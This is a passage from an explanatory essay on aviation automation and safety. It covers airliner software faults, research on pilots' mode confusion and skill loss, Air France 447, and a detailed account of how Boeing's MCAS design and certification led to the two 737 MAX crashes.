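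Software can make a computer vulnerable to radiation. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains that a high-energy particle can flip a single bit in a computer's memory or processor, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Aircraft designers usually protect against this by having several computers do the same calculation and vote on the result. Programmers can also store three copies of each critical value and use the intact copies to repair a damaged one, as Daniels and his colleagues did for the A380's landing gear. Daniels suspects that the other computers did not cross-check L104's new functions and that the software had too little protection of its own, though he presents this as a guess because Airbus has not published the details.

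The investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) was still open in August 2026. The board's factual account, republished by the independent website NTSB Reports (2025), describes the computer's software design as "a possible contributing factor". *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, is similarly cautious about the computer's role. EASA's notice about the directive, however, refers to "a susceptibility introduced by a software update" and links it directly to the JetBlue flight. There is strong evidence that L104 had a weakness, but weaker evidence that a particle caused this pitch-down.

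The safety researcher Peter Ladkin wrote in a mailing-list discussion, *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, that people were astonished because engineers had got the system right, developed it further and then got it wrong. He thought this was unusual for industrial progress. It is less surprising after the Ariane 5 failure. As with the Mars Climate Orbiter, more than one organisation was involved. Thales, which makes the computer, reportedly said it was not responsible for the software behind the function in question.

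### The cost of keeping the old version

Keeping working software unchanged can also leave known dangers in place. Earlier versions of the same A320 software could misinterpret blocked angle-of-attack sensors and activate a protection the aircraft did not need. According to the FAA, this could reduce the crew's control of the aircraft, so regulators required a newer version. Returning to L103+ also meant losing the extra protections that L104 had provided.

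New technology can also remove old hazards, as fly-by-wire seems to have done with some losses of control. On A320s without a later upgrade, the autopilot and automatic throttle disconnect if the flight management system fails or resets, and the pilots suddenly have to fly by hand. Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* describes software that keeps both working. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) reports that the company's autopilot upgrades have reduced such disconnections after system failures by 70%, but that only 52% of the A320 fleet has them.

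About 10% of landings by Airbus aircraft use non-precision approaches, in which pilots lack the precise vertical guidance of a normal instrument landing, yet these approaches account for over 85% of the accidents in which a crew flies a sound aircraft into the ground. Airbus offers a function that makes these approaches look and feel much like a normal instrument landing, but only 17% of A320s have it. Airbus has an interest in promoting its upgrades, though it provides some of the software free.

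Whether a change is worth the risk depends partly on how much danger is left to remove. Fly-by-wire arrived when loss of control was killing many people, so it could do a lot of good even if it introduced some new faults. The L104 software upgrade offered less benefit, because Airbus had counted no fatal loss-of-control accidents on its own aircraft in the previous ten years. An error in the software could also affect thousands of jets at once. The upgrade was still reasonable, because Airbus had recorded a serious upset about every two years, and any of these could have ended in a crash.

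Airlines could limit the danger by installing new software on a few aircraft first. This would catch common faults, but not rare ones. If 50 aircraft each made 2,000 flights with an update over a year, a fault that appears once in 5 million flights would have only a 2% chance of showing up.

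## What happens to people when a computer does the controlling?

When software goes wrong in flight, the pilots have to deal with it, often after computers have done nearly all the flying for hours. Flying by hand involves moving the controls, watching the aircraft respond and correcting it. Pilots of modern airliners mostly enter a route into the flight management system, choose how the autopilot should follow it and check that the aircraft stays on it. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe this as a change from "active manipulator" of the aircraft to supervisor of its automation.

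Control room operators have gone through the same change, and drivers of partly automated cars and doctors who check an AI program's diagnoses now face a version of it. Supervisors have less to do than operators did, but they still have to be able to do the operator's job at short notice, usually when something has gone wrong.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation can make the human part of the work harder. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from aircraft. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

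1. Designers tend to see operators as unreliable and inefficient, so they automate as much as they can.
2. They can't automate a task they don't know how to specify. The operator gets whatever is left, which usually includes watching the automation and taking over when it can't cope.
3. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice. A skilled operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, while an unskilled one makes it swing above and below the target. After years of monitoring, a skilled operator may have become an unskilled one.
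4. It also requires an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to act at once can't do that.
5. A takeover usually means that something is wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual and less other work.
6. People are bad at watching for rare events, and their attention fades after about half an hour. An alarm can watch for them, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working.
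7. The designer installed the computer because it decides faster or better than the operator, who therefore can't check its decisions as it makes them.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, if that was unrealistic, having them practise on simulators.

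She also wanted automation to fail obviously, because a computer that compensates for a growing fault can hide it. In 1985, an engine on a China Airlines 747 lost power high over the Pacific. The autopilot held the aircraft steady while the crew tried to restart the engine, so they did not notice how much it was correcting. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before he regained control.

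The sixth step is overstated. Bainbridge calls it "impossible" to maintain effective attention for more than half an hour, but the experiments behind this claim found only that people missed more signals as time passed. The other steps are hard to fault for any machine whose designer relies on a person as the backup. But the paper is an argument without measurements of its own, so it doesn't show how much worse people become or whether this outweighs what the automation prevents. Researchers have since tested its main steps separately.

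### Mode confusion

Mode confusion occurs when an operator thinks the automation is in one mode but it is in another. An airliner's autopilot has several modes for climbing and descending, and it sometimes changes mode without a command, such as when the aircraft reaches its target altitude.

Sarter and Woods asked 20 airline pilots to fly a one-hour route from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had flown aircraft with glass cockpits for an average of about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their training. Fewer than six pilots had trouble with routine tasks, such as changing the route. But more than 14 of the 20 had difficulty with each of seven other tasks, which tested whether they could predict the automation's behaviour or handle it in unusual situations.

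One of these tasks was to explain how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle controls the engines. If a pilot pulls the throttle levers back without disconnecting the automatic throttle, it pushes them forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out the disconnection, and one of the four who included it did not know what it was for.

Later in the flight, the researchers cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Two symbols disappeared from the display, and some pilots took several minutes to realise what had happened, although they were looking directly at the display.

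The pilots described the abandoned takeoff rather than performing it, and some might have reacted correctly if they had felt the levers move. The study also had no comparison group of pilots in older cockpits, so it doesn't show that automation made pilots worse overall. But it shows that pilots can still have large gaps in their knowledge after 1,000 hours of experience, probably because the situations that would expose those gaps are rare. Experience did help with common tasks. Five of the six trainees at least once entered a new target and forgot to activate the mode that would use it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots.

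On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 approaching Strasbourg in the dark descended far too quickly and hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The pilots set the descent with a knob that controlled either its angle or its rate, depending on the mode. In angle mode, "-3.3" on the display meant 3.3 degrees, or roughly 800 feet per minute at approach speed. In rate mode, "-33" meant 3,300 feet per minute, about four times as fast.

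Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how well people keep track of automated systems, lists this as a "possible" mode error. Her caution is justified because French investigators considered mode confusion a likely explanation but could not prove it or entirely rule out a fault in the control unit. If the crew did confuse the modes, this was a component-interaction accident, because the knob, display and autopilot all worked as specified. The airline had not installed terrain warning systems, which might have alerted the crew. Airbus later changed the display to show vertical speed with four digits, so the two settings no longer look alike.

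### Out of the loop

Operators are out of the loop when they have stopped following a process closely enough to take it over well. In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this with a computer program that helped people make navigation decisions on a simulated car journey. When the program failed, people who had left the decisions to it knew less about their situation and took longer to decide. People who had kept some control over the decisions lost less awareness.

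Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, divided the work more finely. Thirty students had to clear coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached its centre. Kaber and Endsley split this task into watching the screen, thinking of options, choosing one and carrying it out. They compared ten ways of sharing these four jobs between student and computer, from fully manual to fully automatic. Each student did four ten-minute trials, and in two of them the automation failed three times, leaving the student to work by hand for a minute.

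While the automation worked, students missed the most boxes under manual control. They dealt with the most boxes when they made the decisions and the computer carried them out. But in a fuller account of the experiment, published in 1999, Endsley and Kaber reported that when the automation failed, students recovered better if they had been carrying out the actions themselves.

Clearing boxes from a screen is very different from flying an airliner. The experiment probably understates the problem, because the students experienced several failures in 20 minutes, while an airline pilot may go years without a serious one.

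Air France Flight 447 is the best-known accident of this kind. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measured its speed. The timeline below comes from the BEA's final report and uses Universal Time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2:02 | The captain leaves the cockpit to rest. Two co-pilots remain. |
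| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic throttle. One co-pilot takes the controls and raises the nose. |
| 2:10:16 | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds. |
| 2:10:51 | A stall warning begins to sound continuously. The co-pilot keeps the nose up. |
| About 2:11:10 | The aircraft peaks near 38,000 feet and begins to fall. |
| About 2:11:42 | The captain returns. Within seconds the stall warning stops. |
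| 2:14:28 | The recording ends as the aircraft hits the sea. Everyone on board dies. |

The false speed readings lasted less than a minute. If the co-pilot had held the nose and engine power roughly where they were, the aircraft would almost certainly have flown on safely. Instead, he put it into a stall, which the crew never recognized. The loss of the speed readings had also switched the flight computers to alternate law, a mode without the usual stall protection.

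The stall warning made the situation harder to understand. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings of the wing's angle to the air and silenced the warning, even though the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning came back, so the feedback made the correct action seem like a mistake.

*Humanwashing* (2026), a paper on the language of "loops", distinguishes a control loop from an information loop and notes that Endsley and Kiris were mainly concerned with the second. The distinction fits this accident well, because the co-pilot was back in control within seconds but did not know what the aircraft was doing.

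According to the BEA, neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings, so they may have lacked a skill rather than lost track of the flight. Inattention was probably not the main problem, because they had discussed the weather and changed course to avoid some of it about two minutes earlier.

### Lost skill

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested which skills pilots keep. They put 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a full flight simulator and gradually took the automation away. Roughly every two minutes, they also asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight.

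The pilots' hand-eye skills, such as reading the instruments and moving the controls, were mostly intact, although only two of the 16 practised with both the autopilot and its on-screen steering guidance switched off. Their thinking skills were weaker. When they had to navigate with older radio equipment, which none of them practised, they strayed from their assigned altitude on five of 32 occasions, by an average of 4,686 feet. They also had trouble recognising instrument failures when the researchers had secretly disabled the failure warnings.

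Partial automation was sometimes worse than none. After an abandoned landing, pilots steering by hand strayed from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases when they used the automatic throttle and on-screen guidance, but in two of 32 when they used neither. The researchers suspected that some pilots did not fully understand how the automatic throttle worked without the autopilot.

The pilots thought about something other than the flight 20% of the time when everything was automated, compared with 7% when they flew without the autopilot or guidance. Those whose minds wandered more did worse on the thinking tasks. This fits Bainbridge's view that people get little practice from watching a computer, but perhaps those pilots would have been worse navigators anyway.

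Casner and colleagues had no earlier measurements of the pilots they tested, so their results alone can't show that skills declined. They compare their results with a 1971 study, in which researchers trained pilots, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. In that study too, hand-eye skills lasted well but thinking skills did not. Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that pilots forget how to reason about a flight before they forget how to move the controls.

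On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of the 307 people on board died. The weather was clear, but the radio signal that gives vertical guidance was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent by eye. The pilot at the controls had almost 10,000 flying hours but was still training on the 777.

The aircraft was too high, and the pilot tried to bring it down but selected a mode that made it start to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back. This put the automatic throttle into a "hold" mode, in which it stopped maintaining the aircraft's speed, though he believed it still would. The speed fell to 103 knots, 34 below the target, and none of the three pilots in the cockpit reacted in time.

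US investigators found that the airline had encouraged its pilots to use as much automation as possible and gave them little chance to fly by hand. They recommended more manual flying. But the accident is weaker evidence for lost skill than people often assume, because the pilot was new to the aircraft and had also misunderstood the hold mode, which steering practice would not have taught him. The skills he lacked, such as watching the speed and knowing what the throttle would do, are closer to the thinking skills in Casner's study than to the hand-eye ones.

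### Does more automation make failures worse?

Before 2014, few studies had systematically compared degrees of automation, and *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes their results as "somewhat mixed". Many researchers assumed that a medium degree was best, since it would keep people involved and still give them most of the benefits.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments. As the degree of automation increased, routine performance improved and, less clearly, people's workload fell. But people knew less about the situation and did worse when the automation failed. These harms were most likely when the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do, for example from marking storms on a map to picking the route around them. The analysis suggests that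 no intermediate degree of automation gives all the benefits without the harms. Because the researchers counted which effects were statistically significant, their analysis is better evidence for the direction of the trade-off than for its size.

The result may not apply outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such experiments to predict how people will perform in a complex workplace. They later looked for the trade-off among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator and did not find it. Experienced operators working in teams may keep better track of the process than students working alone.

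Recent papers have not settled the matter. Johnson (2025) cites the trade-off as an established finding but does not test it. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the research on drivers as mixed, because some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on and others did not. Barshi writes that the aviation industry is still struggling with the supervisory role, more than 30 years after researchers first described pilots' surprise at what their automation was doing.

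Even if the trade-off is real, more automation can still reduce accidents. Suppose crews who fly by hand face 1,000 difficult situations a year and mishandle one in 100, causing ten accidents. Automation then handles 950 of these safely, but leaves the crews so out of practice that they mishandle one in 20 of the remaining 50. Their error rate is five times as high, but accidents fall from ten a year to an average of 2.5. This would explain how airline travel could become much safer while accidents like Air France 447 still happened.

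### Is "human error" a cause or a symptom?

An investigator would find a mistake by the crew in each of those 2.5 accidents. Leveson argues that such a mistake is a symptom of a system that needs redesign. Operators are almost always part of the chain of events before an accident, so an investigator can almost always name one of their actions as the cause. *Perspectives on Human Error* similarly argues that the search for causes tends to stop at the people closest to the accident.

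MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Reasons for Accidents* recounts Leveson's example of railway workers in the late nineteenth century. In seven years, about 16,000 died and 170,000 were disabled while coupling trains, and managers blamed the workers. The government then banned coupling by hand, and the death rate fell, presumably without any change in how careful the workers were.

Her main modern example is the 1995 crash near Cali. The American Airlines crew had accepted a shorter approach at the last minute and were in a hurry. Their chart identified a radio beacon called Rozo by the letter R, but when they entered R into the flight management system, the first beacon on its list was a different one near Bogotá, more than 100 miles away. They selected it, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. By the time they noticed and turned back, high ground was in the way.

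Leveson's slides quote the official cause as the crew's failure to go back to basic radio navigation when computer-assisted navigation "became confusing and demanded an excessive workload". This wording supports her argument well, because investigators acknowledged that the equipment was confusing and overloaded the pilots, but still blamed them for not abandoning it.

But this was only one of four probable causes in the Colombian report. The others included the crew's poor planning of the approach and their decision to continue it despite many signs that they should not. The investigators also looked beyond the crew, listing the computer's naming of beacons and its display of the route as contributing factors.

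One argument for holding individuals responsible is that people in the same situation behave differently. The BEA examined more than a dozen earlier flights on which Airbus crews had lost their speed readings in a similar way to Air France 447, and all of those crews kept control. Leveson answers this kind of argument by pointing out that smoking causes lung cancer even though not every smoker gets it. That is a good reason to count the cockpit's design among the causes, but not to exclude the pilots. The other flights also support her case, because the recorded data did not suggest that those crews had followed the official procedure for unreliable speed either. They may simply have avoided a large mistake that the cockpit did little to prevent.

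Leveson's position is also inconsistent. If all behaviour depends on its context, as she says, then so does the behaviour of designers, who have deadlines, budgets and managers. When she complains that investigators blame operators "rather than designers", she only moves the blame to other people whose errors also have causes. Accountability is also useful in practice, because a pilot who expects no consequences has less reason to follow a tedious checklist. But it does little to prevent honest mistakes, since a person who doesn't know they are in the wrong mode can't be deterred from it.

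Leveson is therefore more convincing about prevention than about blame. A court may reasonably ask whether the Cali crew should have stopped their descent when they were unsure of their position. But changing the list of beacons would do more to prevent another crash than faulting the crew, because thousands of other tired crews will use the same list.

Others conclude from the same accidents that designers should automate more, and Cali also offers some support for this. A ground warning sounded about 12 seconds before impact and the crew pulled up at once, but they had left the speedbrakes (wing panels that slow the aircraft) extended. They might have cleared the mountain if the speedbrakes had retracted automatically, and US investigators asked the FAA to study automatic retraction. The ban on coupling trains by hand also worked by taking the task away from people.

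Bainbridge's argument does not apply where nobody has to take over. Losing the skills of human lift operators has not made passengers less safe, because a faulty lift can stay stopped until a mechanic arrives. An airliner can't stop in the air, so unless its computers can handle every failure, each increase in automation leaves the crew with fewer but more unusual emergencies to handle.

Bainbridge thought the choice should depend on how much time there is. If a process can safely be left for a few minutes, a person can work out what is wrong. If it can go out of control within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If engineers can't make that response reliable and a failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the process. Designers who rely on a person anyway have to assume that the person will understand the problem within a certain time, as Boeing did with 737 MAX pilots.

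## How did these changes combine in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes?

Boeing assumed that if a new software function on the 737 MAX activated by mistake, pilots would start to correct it within three seconds. On two flights it did activate by mistake, and the pilots lost control. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board the two aircraft.

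### Bigger engines and MCAS

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with the A320neo, a version of the A320 with more efficient engines. Boeing put new engines on the 737, which regulators had first certified in 1967, because a new design would have cost much more and taken years longer. The new engines were larger than the old ones, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. When the wing meets the air at a steep angle, the engine casings also produce lift, which pushes the nose up because the casings are so far forward.

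This made the controls feel lighter as the aircraft approached a stall, when regulators want them to feel heavier. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to correct this. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on the Lion Air crash, gives two reasons for the system. MCAS helped the MAX meet the rules on control forces, and it made the aircraft handle enough like earlier 737s that their pilots would not need simulator training. Boeing had offered Southwest Airlines a rebate of $1 million per aircraft if such training proved necessary.

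MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally adjust the stabiliser with an electric motor to "trim" the aircraft, so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the control column. By tilting the stabiliser to push the nose down, MCAS made the pilot pull harder. It worked as follows:

1. One of two flight control computers was in charge on each flight. It read the angle of attack from the sensor on its own side of the aircraft and did not compare it with the other sensor.
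2. MCAS activated if the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the angle exceeded a limit that depended on speed.
3. It tilted the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, which took about nine seconds.
4. When the angle fell again, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
5. If a pilot pressed the electric trim switches, MCAS stopped. Five seconds after the pilot released them, it could start again if the measured angle was still too high.

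The last rule assumed that the pilot had completely undone the movement. If the pilot undid only 1 of the 2.5 degrees, the aircraft was still 1.5 degrees out of trim, and the next activation could add another 2.5 degrees. Pilots who never touched the switches would have faced only one activation.

Boeing also weakened an older protection to accommodate MCAS. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the motor from trimming the nose down. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this cut-off whenever MCAS was active.

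In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed. A false activation could now move the stabiliser four times as far.

### Lion Air Flight 610

The Lion Air aircraft was less than three months old. After repeated faults in the captain's speed and altitude displays, engineers in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on 28 October. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, but the installation test did not reveal this.

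The next flight, to Jakarta, had the same malfunction as the accident flight but landed safely. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, stayed on throughout the flight. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving. After 3 minutes and 40 seconds, the crew recognised a "runaway stabiliser", a known fault in which the trim motor runs when it should not. They switched off the motor and trimmed with a hand wheel for the rest of the flight.

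In the logbook, the captain reported the conflicting speeds and altitudes and a warning light, but not the stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches. The engineer in Jakarta therefore followed procedures that did not include checking the new sensor's readings.

A different crew took off the next morning. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted, and the two pilots' displays again showed different speeds and altitudes. When the flaps came up, the stabiliser moved nose-down for ten seconds. The captain asked for the flaps to go down again, and lowering them kept MCAS off, but they came up a second time about two and a half minutes later, with no discussion of this on the voice recorder.

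KNKT lists 21 activations of MCAS over about the next five minutes, and the crew trimmed the nose back up each time. Meanwhile, the first officer was reading a checklist for unreliable airspeed, which was not the one that would have stopped MCAS. Air traffic controllers added to the crew's workload with eight instructions to change heading.

The captain then asked the first officer to take over. The first officer trimmed the nose up for one to four seconds at a time, while MCAS ran for as long as eight. The stabiliser went from 5.4 units to 0.3, on a scale where one unit is one degree and zero is fully nose-down. He eventually pulled with 103 pounds of force (about 46 kg), but it wasn't enough. The recording ended one minute after he said he had control.

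In control-loop terms, MCAS's process model wrongly represented the aircraft as close to a stall, and the pilots had no process model of MCAS because neither their manual nor their training had described it.

### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

The Ethiopian crew had more information than the Lion Air crew. Boeing told airlines about MCAS within two weeks of the Lion Air crash. Regulators required airlines to pass on instructions for dealing with unwanted stabiliser movement, but did not require formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

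Soon after take-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right sensor's never exceeded 15.3, according to Ethiopia's accident investigators (EAIB, *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ*, 2022).

| Time | What the software did | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 5:38:44 | Set off the captain's stick shaker and began to show him a false, low airspeed | Tried three times to engage the autopilot, which then worked for 32 seconds |
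| 5:40:00 | First MCAS activation: stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units | Pulled with about 90 pounds of force, then trimmed nose-up for two seconds |
| 5:40:22 | Second activation | Trimmed nose-up for nine seconds, to 2.3 units, then switched off the trim motor |
| 5:40:43 | Third activation, with no effect because the motor was off | Pulled together to keep the nose up |
| 5:41:21 | Sounded an overspeed warning, which continued to the end | Tried the hand wheel about half a minute later, without success |
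| 5:43:21 | Fourth activation: stabiliser from 2.3 to 1.0 units | Had switched the motor back on and trimmed nose-up twice, briefly |
| 5:43:44 | Recording ended at about 500 knots | – |

When the pilots switched off the motor, they stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser far from its correct position. The hand wheel probably would not turn because the air was pressing so hard on the stabiliser at that speed. The false sensor reading had also contributed to the speed by corrupting one of the airspeed calculations, which stopped the flight management computer from sending valid commands to the automatic throttle. The pilots received no explicit alert about this, and the engines stayed near take-off power for most of the flight.

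Investigators disagree about the crew's share of the blame. The US National Transportation Safety Board argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. The one-line summary in BEA's *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* lists inappropriate crew actions alongside MCAS.

This crew found the right switches within 38 seconds of the first activation but still died. They would probably have survived if they had reduced power and trimmed the nose fully up before switching off the motor. If the instructions worked only for pilots who also managed speed and trim correctly during a false stall warning, they were a poor defence against a malfunction that a single broken sensor could start.

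The agencies also disagree about what broke the sensor. NTSB investigators concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. EAIB points to electrical and flight control problems in the months before the crash and says a bird strike can't explain them. The disagreement hardly matters for the design of MCAS, because bird strikes and electrical faults are both foreseeable.

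### How Boeing and the FAA assessed the danger

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning it would significantly reduce safety margins or significantly increase the crew's workload. Either of the two more serious ratings, "hazardous" and "catastrophic", would have required a failure modes and effects analysis and a fault tree. Boeing did neither for MCAS because of the lower rating. KNKT concludes that the failure modes and effects analysis could have identified the danger of relying on a single sensor.

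The rating depended on assumptions about how pilots would respond. Boeing followed guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and assumed that they would notice the movement at once, react within three seconds and trim away the extra force on the column. It also assumed that, if necessary, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and switch off the motor from memory.

On the Lion Air accident flight, the captain pulled back on the control column within two seconds of the first MCAS activation, but he did not use the trim switches until MCAS had run for ten seconds. Pulling back is a natural response to a falling nose, and on older 737s it would also have stopped the trim motor.

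Boeing tested its assumptions in a simulator, but engineers only made the stabiliser move. They did not simulate a false sensor reading, so the test pilots did not have to deal with a stick shaker and conflicting displays at the same time. Engineers and pilots discussed repeated activations but decided that these were no worse than one, because the crew would correct each completely.

Boeing kept the same rating for MCAS after increasing its power in 2016. It is unclear how well Boeing tested the change. One passage in KNKT's report says that Boeing evaluated the larger movement in its simulator and rated it "minor", while another says that nobody simulated a movement of 2.5 degrees. Either way, Boeing considered the high-speed version, whose limit had barely changed, more dangerous.

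In the same month, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials he asked had heard about the original version but not about the increase. Pilots of earlier 737s prepared for the MAX with a lesson of about an hour on a tablet.

Many aircraft also lacked a working alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors. Boeing had intended all of them to have it, but a software error meant that it worked only if the airline had bought an optional display. About 20% of airlines had bought the display, but Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and scheduled a correction for 2020. The alert would not have told pilots what to do about MCAS, but after the Denpasar flight it would probably have led engineers to the faulty sensor.

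The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing. US law allows this because the agency can't check every part of every aircraft itself, and Boeing had held this authority since 2009. A 2011 government audit found that people acting for the FAA at one manufacturer had made about 90% of the decisions on whether a new aircraft met the rules. The agency is supposed to be directly involved in safety-critical decisions, but a "major" rating made MCAS look less critical than it was.

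The FAA did not analyse the more powerful version of MCAS, and its rules did not require it to. An international review that the agency later commissioned concluded that FAA engineers would probably have demanded a closer examination if they had fully understood the system. The reviewers thought this examination would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevators, the surfaces that pilots move with the column. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion after US prosecutors charged it with defrauding the FAA.

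### Which of the four changes contributed?

All four of Leveson's changes contributed to the crashes, but several important factors fit none of them.

| Factor | Closest change |
|---|---|
| MCAS acted on one sensor and repeated its command after incomplete corrections | Computer control |
| One false reading set off MCAS, a stall warning and wrong speeds and altitudes | Complexity |
| The stabiliser motor had a new function, for which Boeing disabled an old protection | New technology |
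| Pilots were the backup for automation they did not know about or had only read about | Human roles |
| Boeing was competing with Airbus and wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training | None |
| The FAA delegated much of its work and did not analyse the stronger MCAS | None |
| Engineers installed a faulty sensor, and a captain's report was incomplete | None |

Of these changes, the evidence is strongest that computer control contributed to the crashes. MCAS did what its specification required, but the specification was dangerous, so the error was in the requirements. Software also made it easy to increase the system's power late in development.

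New technology is the least convincing explanation of the four. Angle-of-attack sensors and trim motors were old technology, and Boeing had already put a version of MCAS on a military tanker, the KC-46, where pilots could override it by moving the control column. Boeing therefore had experience with a safer arrangement but did not use it on the MAX.

The changes were dangerous mainly in combination. With MCAS's original limit of 0.6 degrees, each false activation would have been far easier to correct. Without the stall warning and the conflicting displays, the Lion Air crew might have noticed that the trim was the main problem. If they had known about MCAS, they would have had a better chance of recognising its activation, as the previous crew eventually recognised a runaway stabiliser.

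Competition and cost pressures predate computers, but they influenced how Boeing handled the other changes. Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training, which was one reason it added MCAS and gave it a motive to present MCAS as a small addition. If Boeing had accepted the cost of training, pilots could have practised handling a false activation before they faced one in flight.

The crashes are also an imperfect example of Leveson's new kind of accident. Both began with a faulty sensor, so they were component-failure accidents, unlike the one at Warsaw, where the sensors gave correct readings. The sensor faults led to disaster because of how MCAS and the pilots responded to them.

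### A chain of events?

Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, said accidents "always involve a chain of events". He counted both MCAS and the pilots as links in the chain and said a software fix would break it. Leveson agrees that the software needed fixing, but she asks why the links existed. In her slides she asks about competition with Airbus, the FAA's resources and the certification process, and whether relying on one sensor was just an engineer's mistake. She wrote this before the accident reports were available and says she was speculating.

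The official findings support much of what she suspected. KNKT judged the design and certification of MCAS inadequate. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) reports that the investigators also blamed a lack of information about how to deal with a failure. According to Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), they listed nine contributing factors.

Ethiopia's investigators put more of the blame on the software. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes their finding that the probable cause was MCAS repeatedly commanding the nose down in response to a false angle-of-attack reading. The investigators left the American comments out of their report, so NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself.

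Removing one link can prevent the same accident from happening again, so Muilenburg's account is not wrong, but it doesn't help to find other functions with similar flaws. Boeing told investigators that it made the same assumptions about pilots when it assessed flight controls on all its models. Repairing MCAS would not correct those assumptions, which is the best argument for Leveson's approach. The assumptions do not always lead to disaster, however, since airlines flew Boeing's 777 for 18 years before an accident killed anyone on board.

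Leveson also criticises the argument that the design can't have caused the crashes because other pilots flew the MAX safely. The argument is even weaker than she suggests, because most of those pilots never had a false sensor reading and so never had to overcome the flaw.

### The repair and the record since

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. Boeing changed MCAS in three ways:

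- It activates only if both sensors agree.
- It activates only once in response to a false reading.
- Pilots can always override it with the control column.

The FAA also required simulator training for all MAX pilots. With only two sensors, the computers can't determine which one is wrong when the readings disagree, so MCAS switches off. This is acceptable only if the aircraft is safe without MCAS. In 2020, after evaluating test flights with MCAS turned off, American, Canadian and European regulators suggested that the MAX might have met the certification standards without it.

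The MAX had two fatal crashes in its first 22 months of airline service. It had none between its return to service and the end of 2025, the last year in Boeing's 2026 accident summary, although many more were flying by then. This is good evidence that the repair worked, but weaker evidence that Boeing solved its wider problems. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an almost new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight because bolts were missing. Nobody died, and the accident had nothing to do with MCAS.

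## Why did established safety analysis miss such accidents, and do newer methods do better?

Engineers did not always apply the established methods properly. Boeing used neither fault trees nor failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) on MCAS, AECL left programming errors out of its fault tree for the Therac-25, and the Mars Polar Lander's reviewers accepted a wrong description of the software. In all three cases, engineers might have prevented the accidents by using these methods more thoroughly or checking the information they had.

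The Warsaw accident is harder to explain this way because every part worked as specified. Applying both methods to a small machine shows what they catch and miss.

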